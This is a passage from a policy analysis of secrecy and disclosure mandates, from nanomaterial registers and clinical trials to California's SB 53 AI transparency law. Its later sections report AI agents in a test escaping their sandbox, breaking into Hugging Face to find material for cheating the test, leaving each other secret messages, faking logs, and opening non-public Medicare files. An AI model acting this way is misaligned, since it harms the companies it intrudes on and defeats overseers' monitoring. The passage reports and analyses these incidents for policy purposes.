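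Early agreement helped too. Breit's committee acted before anyone had published the most important results, while the advisers on H5N1 started after Fouchier had spoken at a conference. People also kept secrets more willingly when they shared the government's goal or depended on it for their living. American physicists in 1940 feared a German bomb, whereas most cryptographers in the 1990s thought the government was wrong, and some deliberately got around its rules.

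Any list like this is biased, because historians can only study secrets that eventually came out, and some discoveries may still be secret. The record therefore probably makes secrecy look less effective than it is. It may also omit some of the harm secrecy does, since nobody can count the inventions people would have made if they had known about a secret one.

### AI against this record

Frontier AI partly meets one of these conditions, because training a leading model takes thousands of scarce chips. But chips do less to protect AI than uranium does to protect nuclear weapons, because someone who steals a model's weights can skip training, the most expensive step, and needs far less hardware to run the model.

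The other conditions mostly don't hold. Researchers had published the basic methods of modern AI long before governments took an interest in restricting them. Thousands of people understand the subject well, and they regularly move between rival companies. AI also has no equivalent of the one editor whose office handled American physics, and researchers can post a paper online the day they finish it.

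Companies' own secrets have been short-lived. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but kept its training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with its weights and a description of its training. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, which may have been the most useful thing for a rival to know. A government could make it a crime to reveal such methods, but it couldn't stop scientists in another country from having the same idea.

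Governments would have a better chance of keeping model weights secret. Nobody can rediscover a model's weights by reasoning alone, and they are stored on the computers of a few companies that already want to protect them. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule would have been looser for companies based in the United States and 18 allied places, while applicants in most other countries could have expected a refusal.

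The rule didn't apply to weights that a developer had already published, and it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. These exemptions apparently reflected a lesson from the encryption dispute, that there is little point in controlling something people can download. But they let foreign developers reduce the rule's reach by releasing better open models. Foreign developers could also train capable models without reaching the rule's threshold, since by one estimate R1 had taken only about a twenty-fifth as many operations.

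Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Because the control never operated, it provides no evidence about whether such a rule would work. Its withdrawal suggests that a government may find it hard to maintain a policy of secrecy when its own companies want to sell the technology abroad.

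The Atomic Energy Act may already restrict some models. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if people can get secret information about nuclear weapons out of an open model, its weights might be born secret. For a closed model with effective filters, perhaps only the forbidden answers would be born secret. No court has decided this, and the government would have to explain why a model that pieces together public sources is more dangerous than the sources. The judge in the *Progressive* case accepted that piecing together public information can make it more dangerous, but his decision doesn't bind other courts.

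If they are right, the act could also discourage disclosure. A prosecutor would have to show that a developer had reason to believe somebody would use the information to harm the United States. Zhang and Henderson note that a company's public warnings about nuclear risks could help show this. A developer that tested its model carefully and published its concerns might therefore be easier to prosecute than one that never tested for risks. Congress could remove the problem by barring prosecutors from using legally required risk reports as evidence of intent.

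## What disclosure mandates achieved for nanomaterials, chemicals and clinical trials

Governments have found it hard both to make people publish and to stop them. Nanomaterials are a useful precedent for AI because several countries required companies to disclose them while scientists still knew little about the risks. Mandates on pollution, drug trials and patents have run for longer, so researchers could measure their effects.

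### Asking companies to volunteer

Britain began by asking companies to volunteer data on engineered nanomaterials. Defra (2009), the British environment department, explained that there was very little evidence on the risks of these materials, which made it hard to judge whether existing rules covered them. It hoped the data would help fill the gap. Before the scheme opened, the department sent a consultation document to more than 120 organisations and received 37 replies.

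DEFRA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme ran from September 2006 to September 2008 and received 11 submissions, nine from industry and two from academia, according to CSEP Library (2009). The consultation had drawn more than three times as many respondents. Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, notes that DEFRA received no new submissions in one quarter.

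The American Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a voluntary programme for nanoscale materials in January 2008, after contacting more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. In the basic part, companies sent what they already knew about a material's properties, hazards and uses. In the in-depth part, they would work with the agency to produce new test data. EPA's interim report, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2009), lists 29 companies and associations in the basic part by December 2008, covering 123 materials, and four companies in the in-depth part.

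The agency said the programme "can be considered successful" but admitted that many gaps in the safety data remained. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, pointed out that the agency had identified more than 1,800 nanomaterials likely to be on the market, so the submissions covered about 7% of them. The agency also couldn't tell whether participants had reported all their materials. It concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials."

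The public learned less than EPA did, because the agency did not post submissions containing confidential business information. *Non-Confidential Submissions under the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* shows that EPA did post others online, from companies such as BASF and DuPont. EDF complained in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* that the submissions held little safety data anyway.

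The theory of voluntary disclosure would predict these results, because few customers knew which products contained nanomaterials, let alone which makers had ignored a government questionnaire. A company that took part spent staff time, perhaps revealed some secrets, and got little in return.

### The first compulsory rules

In December 2006, Berkeley, California, passed what was probably the first local law in the United States on nanomaterials. Any business in the city that makes or uses manufactured nanoparticles must tell the city what it knows about their toxicity and how it will handle, monitor and dispose of them. The law doesn't require new tests, so a company can report that its material's toxicity is unknown.

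Berkeley's law had a narrow reach because much of the area's nanotechnology research takes place at a state university and a federal laboratory, which a city generally can't regulate. Cambridge, Massachusetts, another city with many laboratories, considered a similar law, but in 2008 its health department advised against one for the time being.

France then went much further with a 2010 law that required companies to file an annual declaration. Filing began in January 2013 through a website called R-Nano. Four other compulsory schemes followed.

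| Scheme | Who reports | How often | Some of those left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, from 2013 | Makers, importers and distributors of more than 100 grams of a substance a year | Yearly | Sales to consumers |
| Denmark, first reports in 2015 | Makers and importers of certain consumer products that contain or release nanomaterials | Yearly | Food, medicines, cosmetics and many pigments |
| Belgium, from 2016 | Companies that supply more than 100 grams a year to professional users | Before the first sale, with yearly updates | Medicines, food and biocides |
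| United States, 2017 rule | Makers and processors | Once, with later notices for new materials | Most small businesses; small amounts used only for research |
| Sweden, first reports in 2019 | Companies that already report to the national register of chemical products | Yearly | Companies with a turnover below 5 million kronor |

The American rule came eight years after the EPA's disappointing interim report. Companies had until August 2018 to report any nanomaterial they had made or processed in the previous three years, including its production volume, uses, exposure and known health effects. They had to search their records but didn't have to run new tests. The duty mostly applied once, so the agency learned about the market in the late 2010s but had no regular way to track changes.

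### What France collects and what the public sees

Each French declaration covers one substance. The company reports the substance's chemical name, particle size, surface properties, quantity and uses, and lists its professional customers. A customer that resells the substance to other businesses must make its own declaration, so officials should in principle be able to trace the substance from the factory to its last professional user.

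Most of the information in France's nanomaterial declarations is confidential by default. The environment ministry's *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026) explains that chemical names and uses are public, while detailed physical descriptions, the quantities each company handles, trade names and customers are confidential. The ministry also publishes national totals and a broad tonnage range for each kind of substance. Companies can ask to keep the chemical name or use confidential too, but they did so in only 127 of the 9,051 declarations that French organisations filed in 2025.

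People therefore can't use the register to find out whether a particular paint contains nanoparticles. Labels can be more informative in the few cases where they are compulsory. For example, a separate European law requires cosmetics makers to print "nano" in brackets after any nanomaterial ingredient.

In 2025, 1,092 French organisations reported that they had produced about 225,000 tonnes of nanomaterials and imported about 114,000 in 2024, for a total of 339,905 tonnes. Nearly all of this consisted of long-established materials. Silica and carbon black, the soot-like powder that strengthens tyres, made up about 95% of production by weight.

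The total had been around 300,000 tonnes since 2021, down from 476,000 in 2016. The number of French declarants has fallen by about a quarter since 2014. Fewer companies may be using nanomaterials, or fewer may be reporting them, but the register's figures don't show which.

A user of the public register, quoted by the campaigning French outlet Inf'OGM, noticed that farming had more declarants than any other sector, although nobody officially sells a product as a nanopesticide. The ministry's figures are consistent with this, with pesticides and similar products making up 52% of the product types that companies listed in 2025. But these figures count entries, not tonnes. If 50 grain merchants stock the same pesticide, all 50 have to declare it, so a long supply chain can make a product look more common than it is.

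### Missing and unusable data

The French register has collected many declarations from companies but little useful information. *Nanomaterials*, an assessment by ANSES, the health and safety agency that runs the register, examined 52,000 declarations from 2013 to 2017. It found that 90% of the data describing the materials, such as their particle size and surface area, were unusable. Only 10% of the declarations gave correct information about how people used the materials.

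One cause was that the form allowed companies to answer "information unavailable". Another was that companies could copy a supplier's data without seeing all of it. A supplier can give its customer a declaration number, which the customer enters to import the description of the substance. The customer needn't see more of it than the chemical name. This saves a great deal of work, but one error at the top of the supply chain can spread to dozens of declarations by companies that have no way of noticing it.

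The ministry removed the "unavailable" option for some fields in 2022. That year 27% of declarations still lacked a surface area, according to ANSES's *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026), and roughly another quarter gave values that made no sense. The agency observed that making a field compulsory ensures that companies fill it in, but not that they do so truthfully. Companies also still struggle with some questions. In 2025 they answered "other" 86% of the time when asked what kind of article the substance would end up in.

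The authorities haven't made full use of the register either. The law lets them demand further data from a declarant, including toxicity tests and exposure measurements, but by January 2026, 13 years after the register opened, they had never done so. Public health bodies have made a little over 28 requests for data in that time, for work such as a study of construction workers' exposure to titanium dioxide.

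The original purpose was to help assess risks, but the results have been limited. France knows roughly how many tonnes of nanomaterial it uses each year, but Santé publique France's *Dispositif national EpiNano. Bilan et perspectives* (2025) reports that the number of workers who might be exposed is still undetermined. In *Report on the EpiNano National Program*, Chami, Delabre and colleagues (2025) explain that the agency has stopped its programme for monitoring these workers in its current form, because the data were too difficult to collect for the programme to meet its aims.

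### How the definition decides who reports

The French register covers materials deliberately made at the nanoscale in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Because the rule counts particles rather than weight, a material can qualify even if nanoparticles make up very little of its weight. A particle 1,000 nanometres across weighs as much as 8,000 particles of the same material that are 50 nanometres across, because weight rises with the cube of the diameter.

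The American rule of 2017 instead uses weight, leaving out a substance if nanoscale particles make up less than 1% of it. The rule also covers only materials that have new properties because of their size. The table applies both tests to two imaginary powders of solid, round grains.

| Mixture | Nanoscale share by number | Nanoscale share by weight | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
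| 60 grains of 50 nm for every 40 of 1,000 nm | 60% | 0.02% | Reportable | Not reportable |
| 40 grains of 90 nm for every 60 of 110 nm | 40% | 27% | Not reportable | Reportable if its size gives it new properties |

Neither test measures danger. A company could also change its legal duties by making the second powder slightly coarser or finer, even if the powder's effect on people's lungs stayed the same. ANSES wants France to lower its 50% threshold because materials with a smaller share of nanoparticles may still be harmful.

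The European Commission has moved in the other direction. In June 2022 it recommended a new definition for use across European law, which fixes the threshold at 50%. The previous version let regulators set it as low as 1% where health or the environment justified it. The new definition covers only solid particles, and it excludes single molecules and any material with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre. The first powder in the table has about 6.02, so it would be excluded if its grains were slightly larger.

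French officials asked ANSES what would happen if the register adopted this definition. The agency applied it to the 10,097 declarations that French organisations had filed in 2022. It expected 9,062 to stay on the register, about 90% by number and 97% by weight. Only three would almost certainly disappear, and another 106 might, depending on how companies read the definition. The remaining 926 lacked the data needed to decide, although most were pigments that would probably stay.

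The change could matter more than these figures suggest. ANSES warned that the doubtful cases were mostly newer and more complex materials, such as polymers and the tiny fatty capsules that carry drugs or cosmetics. The register would still cover carbon black, which industry has used for generations, but might no longer cover new materials whose risks are less well known. The agency also worried about the definition's requirement that the particles within a clump be "identifiable". A company could argue that the particles in silica, France's largest nanomaterial by production, aren't.

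### Why Europe chose an observatory

Other countries' registers led the European Commission to study whether to create one for the whole European Union. After several years, it decided against the idea. It thought a register would cost companies a lot and partly duplicate REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, and it wasn't convinced that the national registers had made anyone safer. Instead it paid the European Chemicals Agency to run an observatory, a website launched in 2017 that gathers existing information about nanomaterials.

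The Commission's doubts were reasonable, given the quality of the early French data. But an observatory can only include materials that someone has reported. REACH has required specific information on nanomaterials since 2020, but generally only from companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year. In 2025, 72% of the French declarations that gave a production or import figure were for less than a tonne. These materials weigh little in total, but new materials usually start out in small quantities.

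The Commission's decision also made the national registers less useful. A company that sells across Europe faces different definitions, thresholds and forms in France, Belgium, Denmark and Sweden, and officials can't simply add the results together. In 2025 ANSES recommended simplifying the French declaration, ending its exemptions and widening its scope. According to the ministry, France had made no further changes to the system since 2022.

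### Research mostly falls outside the rules

All these schemes cover substances and products much more than discoveries. A French laboratory has to declare a nanomaterial only if it makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams a year. Public research bodies can file a simplified declaration that names a broad family of materials instead of a specific one. They filed 70 of these in 2025, down from 101 the year before. The ministry also applies special confidentiality rules to materials that a company uses only for research and doesn't sell.

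The people who first argued for openness in nanotechnology were worried about molecular assemblers, but the disclosure laws that followed don't cover them. Under the French law, a laboratory that used a working assembler to make a kilogram of material a year would have to declare the material but not the assembler. If it made only 50 grams, it wouldn't have to declare anything. ANSES still regards such machines as speculative, so the gap has done no harm so far.

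### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best-known success of compulsory disclosure is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of pollution that lists each American factory by name. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The law required factories to report how much of several hundred toxic chemicals they released into the air, water and ground, but it did not require them to release less. The government published the first figures in June 1989.

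The economist James Hamilton took 436 companies listed in the inventory and compared each one's share price on the day of publication with the price predicted from the movement of the whole market. The average company lost about $4.1 million in value. The inventory evidently gave investors new information, since share prices would already have reflected what they knew.

Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions by more than other companies in the same industries. Across the country, reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in the first decade.

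Some of that fall in reported releases was probably not real. A factory has to report a chemical only if it handles more than a set amount, typically 25,000 pounds a year if it makes or processes the chemical. A factory that goes from 26,000 pounds to 24,000 drops out of the data, and a careless analyst will count its releases as zero. Lori Bennear estimated that this effect could explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from the government's air monitors and found that the readings didn't always show the large drops that companies reported.

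The inventory also had no control group because it applied to the whole country at once, and new pollution laws were reducing emissions during the same period. A similar mandate for drinking water allowed a better test. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to report contaminants to their customers every year, but only the larger ones had to mail the report to each household. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. They estimated that the mailing requirement cut violations among the larger suppliers by 30 to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57%. Smaller suppliers had to produce the same kind of report, so much of the effect seems to have come from sending it directly to customers.

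### Reporting the results of clinical trials

Drug trials show how the public can be misled when only the regulator sees all the results. Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what had appeared in medical journals. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those had been published. Of the other 36, researchers had published only three as clear failures, presented 11 as if the drug had worked, and left 22 unpublished. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

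The regulator had used these results to decide whether to approve the drugs, but doctors choosing between drugs needed them as well. Tiered disclosure could fail in the same way if the public summaries were too favourable.

Congress responded in 2007 by requiring the sponsors of many trials to post a summary of the results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the main data. Sponsors who fail to do so risk fines of more than $10,000 a day. In September 2019, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the detailed rules that took effect in 2017. Sponsors had reported 41% of them on time and 64% in total, and the government had not yet fined anyone.

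Europe did slightly worse with a similar rule and no effective penalty. Goldacre and colleagues found in 2018 that sponsors had posted results for half of 7,274 trials that were due to report. Companies had reported 68% of theirs, compared with 11% for universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors. Companies have more to lose from a bad result, but drug companies employ whole departments to deal with regulators, while a university researcher may have moved on to another grant or job by the time the report is due.

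Medical journals had more success with a simpler demand. In 2004 the editors of several leading journals announced that they would stop publishing trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance. The editors had no legal power, but researchers badly wanted to publish in their journals. As the deadline passed in 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 in May to 22,714 in October, an increase of 73%.

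Registration may have changed the results that researchers reported. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Researchers began registering such trials in 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 afterwards. One explanation is that researchers who had declared their main measure in advance could no longer pick whichever measure looked best. Medical care also improved over the period, which would have made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, so registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

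### Publishing patent applications after 18 months

Of these cases, patents come closest to a duty to disclose a technical advance. Until 2000, the American patent office kept an application secret while it decided whether to grant the patent, which typically took about three years. Under a 1999 law, it now publishes most applications 18 months after filing, but not those under secrecy orders. Critics had warned that large companies would copy small inventors' ideas, so Congress allowed inventors to opt out if they weren't also seeking patents abroad.

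In a study of 1.8 million patents reported by ZME Science, Stuart Graham and Deepak Hegde found that small American inventors who could have chosen secrecy did so only about 15% of the time, much like everyone else. The patents that inventors kept secret also tended to be less valuable. This is fairly good evidence that inventors feared publication less than their defenders claimed. However, opting out took an extra request, so some inventors may have accepted publication only because it was the default.

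Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu later measured the effect on other inventors. They compared American patents with "twin" patents on the same inventions in Europe, where publication after 18 months was already normal. After the change, other inventors cited the American patents sooner and more often, and filed fewer near-duplicates of existing patents. Research spending rose among listed companies in fields where patents had previously taken longest to appear. Publication seems to have helped people build on one another's work and avoid repeating it.

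The benefits weren't evenly spread. Jinhwan Kim and Kristen Valentine found that innovation rose at companies whose rivals had to reveal more, but fell at companies that had to reveal more themselves. IESE Insight's *When patent disclosure attracts the wrong crowd* describes another drawback, from a study of 1,916 companies between 1999 and 2002. Short-term investors bought shares in the most affected companies before their patent applications became public, apparently hoping to sell at a profit afterwards. According to the study, such investors may push a company away from long-term research, though buying shares for a few months doesn't prove that they did.

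Inventors can also avoid publication by relying on trade secrecy, so the studies measure the effects of disclosure on people who had already decided that a patent was worth it. A disclosure mandate for AI would not offer the option of secrecy.

### What separated the mandates that worked

Almost every application that the patent law covers becomes public because the patent office already has the document and publishes it without further work from the inventor. A trial sponsor has to write a new report after the project is over and the staff have left. Medical journal editors solved this by requiring registration before they would consider a paper. A legislature will probably have more success getting information from a company if it asks while the company still needs something, such as permission to sell. None of the American AI laws lets an official delay a release until the developer has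 published its report.

Readers also have to be able to act on the information. The Toxics Release Inventory gave neighbours and investors the number of pounds of chemicals a named factory released, which they could compare with other factories or with the previous year. A Massachusetts household could complain to its water company. Hardly anyone can act on a report that unnamed French companies imported between 100 and 1,000 tonnes of an oxide, and the officials who could ask those companies for toxicity tests have never done so. Total tonnage may be worth knowing for other reasons, but publishing it doesn't put pressure on any particular company to be more careful.

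Publicity can also raise reporting rates. After Goldacre's group began publishing each sponsor's reporting record by name, and a British parliamentary committee wrote to universities about theirs, many of those universities posted their overdue results, even though the law hadn't changed.

But reports are much easier to count than to check. France received thousands of early declarations, and most of the technical data in them were worthless. Air monitors could expose a factory that understated its emissions because they measured the pollution independently. The FDA's files provided a similar check on the antidepressant trials. Without an independent measurement, a company that submits a neat but false report on time will look better than one that admits it doesn't know.

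## Whether AI disclosure laws have revealed what they were meant to reveal

Of the three state laws, only SB 53, California's disclosure law, has a record to judge, because it took effect in January 2026 and the other two haven't taken effect yet. By the end of November, developers had published safety frameworks under it, and a watchdog had accused one company of violating its own framework. No penalty was publicly known. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, and a California official said the law didn't require OpenAI to report it.

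### What developers have published

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework describes how the company assesses and limits risks from cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had supported the law and already had a voluntary framework, so the document is weak evidence that the law made it reveal more. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) noted that most frontier developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The law's effect should be easier to see at companies that had not published one, and when a company breaks a promise it has published.

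The first known accusation of a broken promise came in February 2026, when a watchdog called the Midas Project said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. Its framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, and the Midas Project said these didn't appear to be in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

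The Midas Project could make this complaint without inside access because OpenAI had published the framework and the report on the model. However, it is hard to show that a developer has broken an ambiguous promise. If a developer can explain what its framework meant in the report on a new model, it can narrow a promise just when keeping it becomes inconvenient.

Nobody has a legal duty to check that the published documents are complete. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticised this gap before the law took effect, and predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with a set of principles for governing AI, and concluded that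 the law provides "disclosure of intentions" where the principles call for verified compliance. Both documents assess the law's design rather than how well companies have followed it.

At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Her remark suggests that the law hasn't given legislators a way to check whether companies are complying, though it isn't evidence that any are breaking the law.

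In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law will have to register from 2029, though an executive order has brought some deadlines forward. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgment. But developers still don't have to hire an auditor, so a company with a poor record can go without an audit.

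### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The latest known edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect. It can therefore serve as a baseline, but it can't show whether the law has worked.

The index in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores 13 companies out of 100 for disclosing particular facts about their main models, such as where the training data came from and how the company monitors the model's use. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

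In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 40, and would have been about 35 without IBM. The previous year's average was 58, but the drop probably overstates the decline in transparency because the 2025 index added new companies and changed some of the questions.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' training data or risks, or about the steps they took to reduce those risks. It concludes that a company's score depended mainly on how much it chose to prioritise transparency, not on incentives across the industry.

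Customers may still have some influence. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses were much more transparent than the rest, averaging around five times as many points on questions about how they built their models. This fits the theory that companies disclose what paying customers want to know, although four companies are a very small sample.

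If SB 53 works, the least transparent frontier developers should score better on risks and safeguards in the next edition, but not necessarily on training data or environmental effects, which the law doesn't cover. Even a large improvement would show only that companies had disclosed more, because a company can score well with a detailed account that leaves out its worst result.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

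In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that should have had no internet access. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes how the models found an unknown flaw in an intermediary server and used it to get online. They then combined stolen credentials with other flaws to get into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI said the models were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

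The table shows who learned what. The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's discovery come from the company's own technical report in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detected irregular activity | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion itself |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
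| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |
| Late August | The evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their findings | The public |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had been hurt, and no public account put the damage near $1 billion.

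But the answer may be less clear than Snow suggested, because SB 53 also covers some cases where a model deceives its own developer. He spoke about two weeks before METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It could plausibly argue this, because about 700 agents had joined an attack that nobody ordered.

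The emergency office has kept to a narrow reading of SB 53. Its spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. Even under a broader reading, the public would have learned nothing from the law, because OpenAI's report would have been confidential. Any report that the European Code required about the released model would also have been confidential.

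OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion the day after discovering it, which people who favour leaving disclosure to developers could cite as support. However, Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public and had good reason to keep looking for the culprit. An incident that nobody else has announced is a better test of voluntary disclosure. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to such an incident, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May.

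OpenAI also limited what the outside investigators could examine. Mission Local reports that they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were or how effectively it had responded. The public therefore learned much more about the agents' behaviour than about the company's.

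Attorney General Rob Bonta has since opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI for information about other incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that attorneys general from 15 states were also seeking information about the attack.

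California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He alleged that it had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

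These claims rest on general laws, which partly supports the view that such laws can deal with a careless AI company. But Bonta could act only once the attack was public. Even if OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack, it could have broken that law by ignoring its own framework, which had to cover the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required annual outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it, so nobody can test the claim. Newsom's office says SB 53 was meant to change as threats changed. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading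 AI Safety Standards* (2026).

OpenAI now wants a stronger law too. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but the public would benefit from the monitoring only if the law also required companies to publish what they found. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes an expert's view that the request might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

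### The Medicare files

In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September.

A faster reporting rule would have helped only if OpenAI knew about the access well before September. California's 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident. If OpenAI's staff found this one in June, a similar duty to tell Australia would have given the government months to secure its systems. But if they found it much later, while reviewing old activity, the deadline would have made little difference, and a duty to monitor agents closely would have been more useful.

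CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI's review of past activity found other incidents, in which its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau. OpenAI said it had notified the affected organisations.

SB 53 wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Opening files doesn't in itself count as a critical safety incident under the law, and companies report such incidents to California officials, not to the victim. A government in Australia's position needs to know both that data was exposed and why an AI agent was in the files. Privacy laws might require a company to notify people whose data it has exposed, but they don't cover why the agent was there.

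### Redactions that outsiders cannot check

SB 53 lets a company remove trade secrets from its published documents, and readers can't check whether the missing passages were trade secrets. Hattingh, who examined the California, New York, Illinois and Michigan bills in draft, points out that even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability could be a trade secret. A company could therefore try to redact what advocates of disclosure most want it to announce.

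Hattingh gives the example of a company that invents an efficient safety test, which competitors could copy if they knew the basic idea. The company might legally redact the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good. In other cases the claim to secrecy might be doubtful, but nobody would find out unless someone challenged it in court.

He proposed two changes. The first would bar companies from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, though they could still redact details for security reasons. The second would require them to send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. American rules on hazardous chemicals already let officials contest trade secrecy claims, and members of the public can ask them to do so. California adopted neither change in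 SB 53.

Hattingh also thinks states should act soon, because a company has a stronger claim for compensation if it could reasonably expect the law to protect its secrets. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients in tobacco products. Nobody had explicitly promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court thought the company could expect it because American law had traditionally allowed such secrecy. The longer states leave AI companies' redactions unchallenged, the more easily those companies can make the same argument.

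Defenders of SB 53 reply that a redacted public document is better than a confidential one. Wiener's press release, on the California State Senate website, contrasts SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, under which companies send their safety plans privately to an agency. The Midas Project's complaint supports this point, since an outsider could hardly have made it about a framework that only officials had seen. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment while experts still disagree about what counts as dangerous behaviour. This is a good reason for the state not to dictate safety methods, but it doesn't justify making a company the only judge of its own redactions.

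### Whistleblowers

An employee who has seen the original document could report an improper redaction, but SB 53 protects relatively few employees. Early drafts covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but amendments in the first week of September 2025 limited protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect both.

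The Public Press goes further and says SB 53 mostly protects people only after somebody has been hurt. This seems too strong. The California Legislature's digest of the act describes an employee who believes in good faith that a company's activities present "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Neither ground requires an injury. But the danger has to come from a catastrophic risk, which excludes many serious problems.

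Suppose an engineer responsible for the safety of OpenAI's hacking tests had worried about the irregular activity in May. Her job would probably qualify her for protection under the clause, but she would also need to believe that the activity pointed to a catastrophic danger or that OpenAI was violating the act, perhaps by ignoring its own framework. A contractor with the same worries would get no protection.

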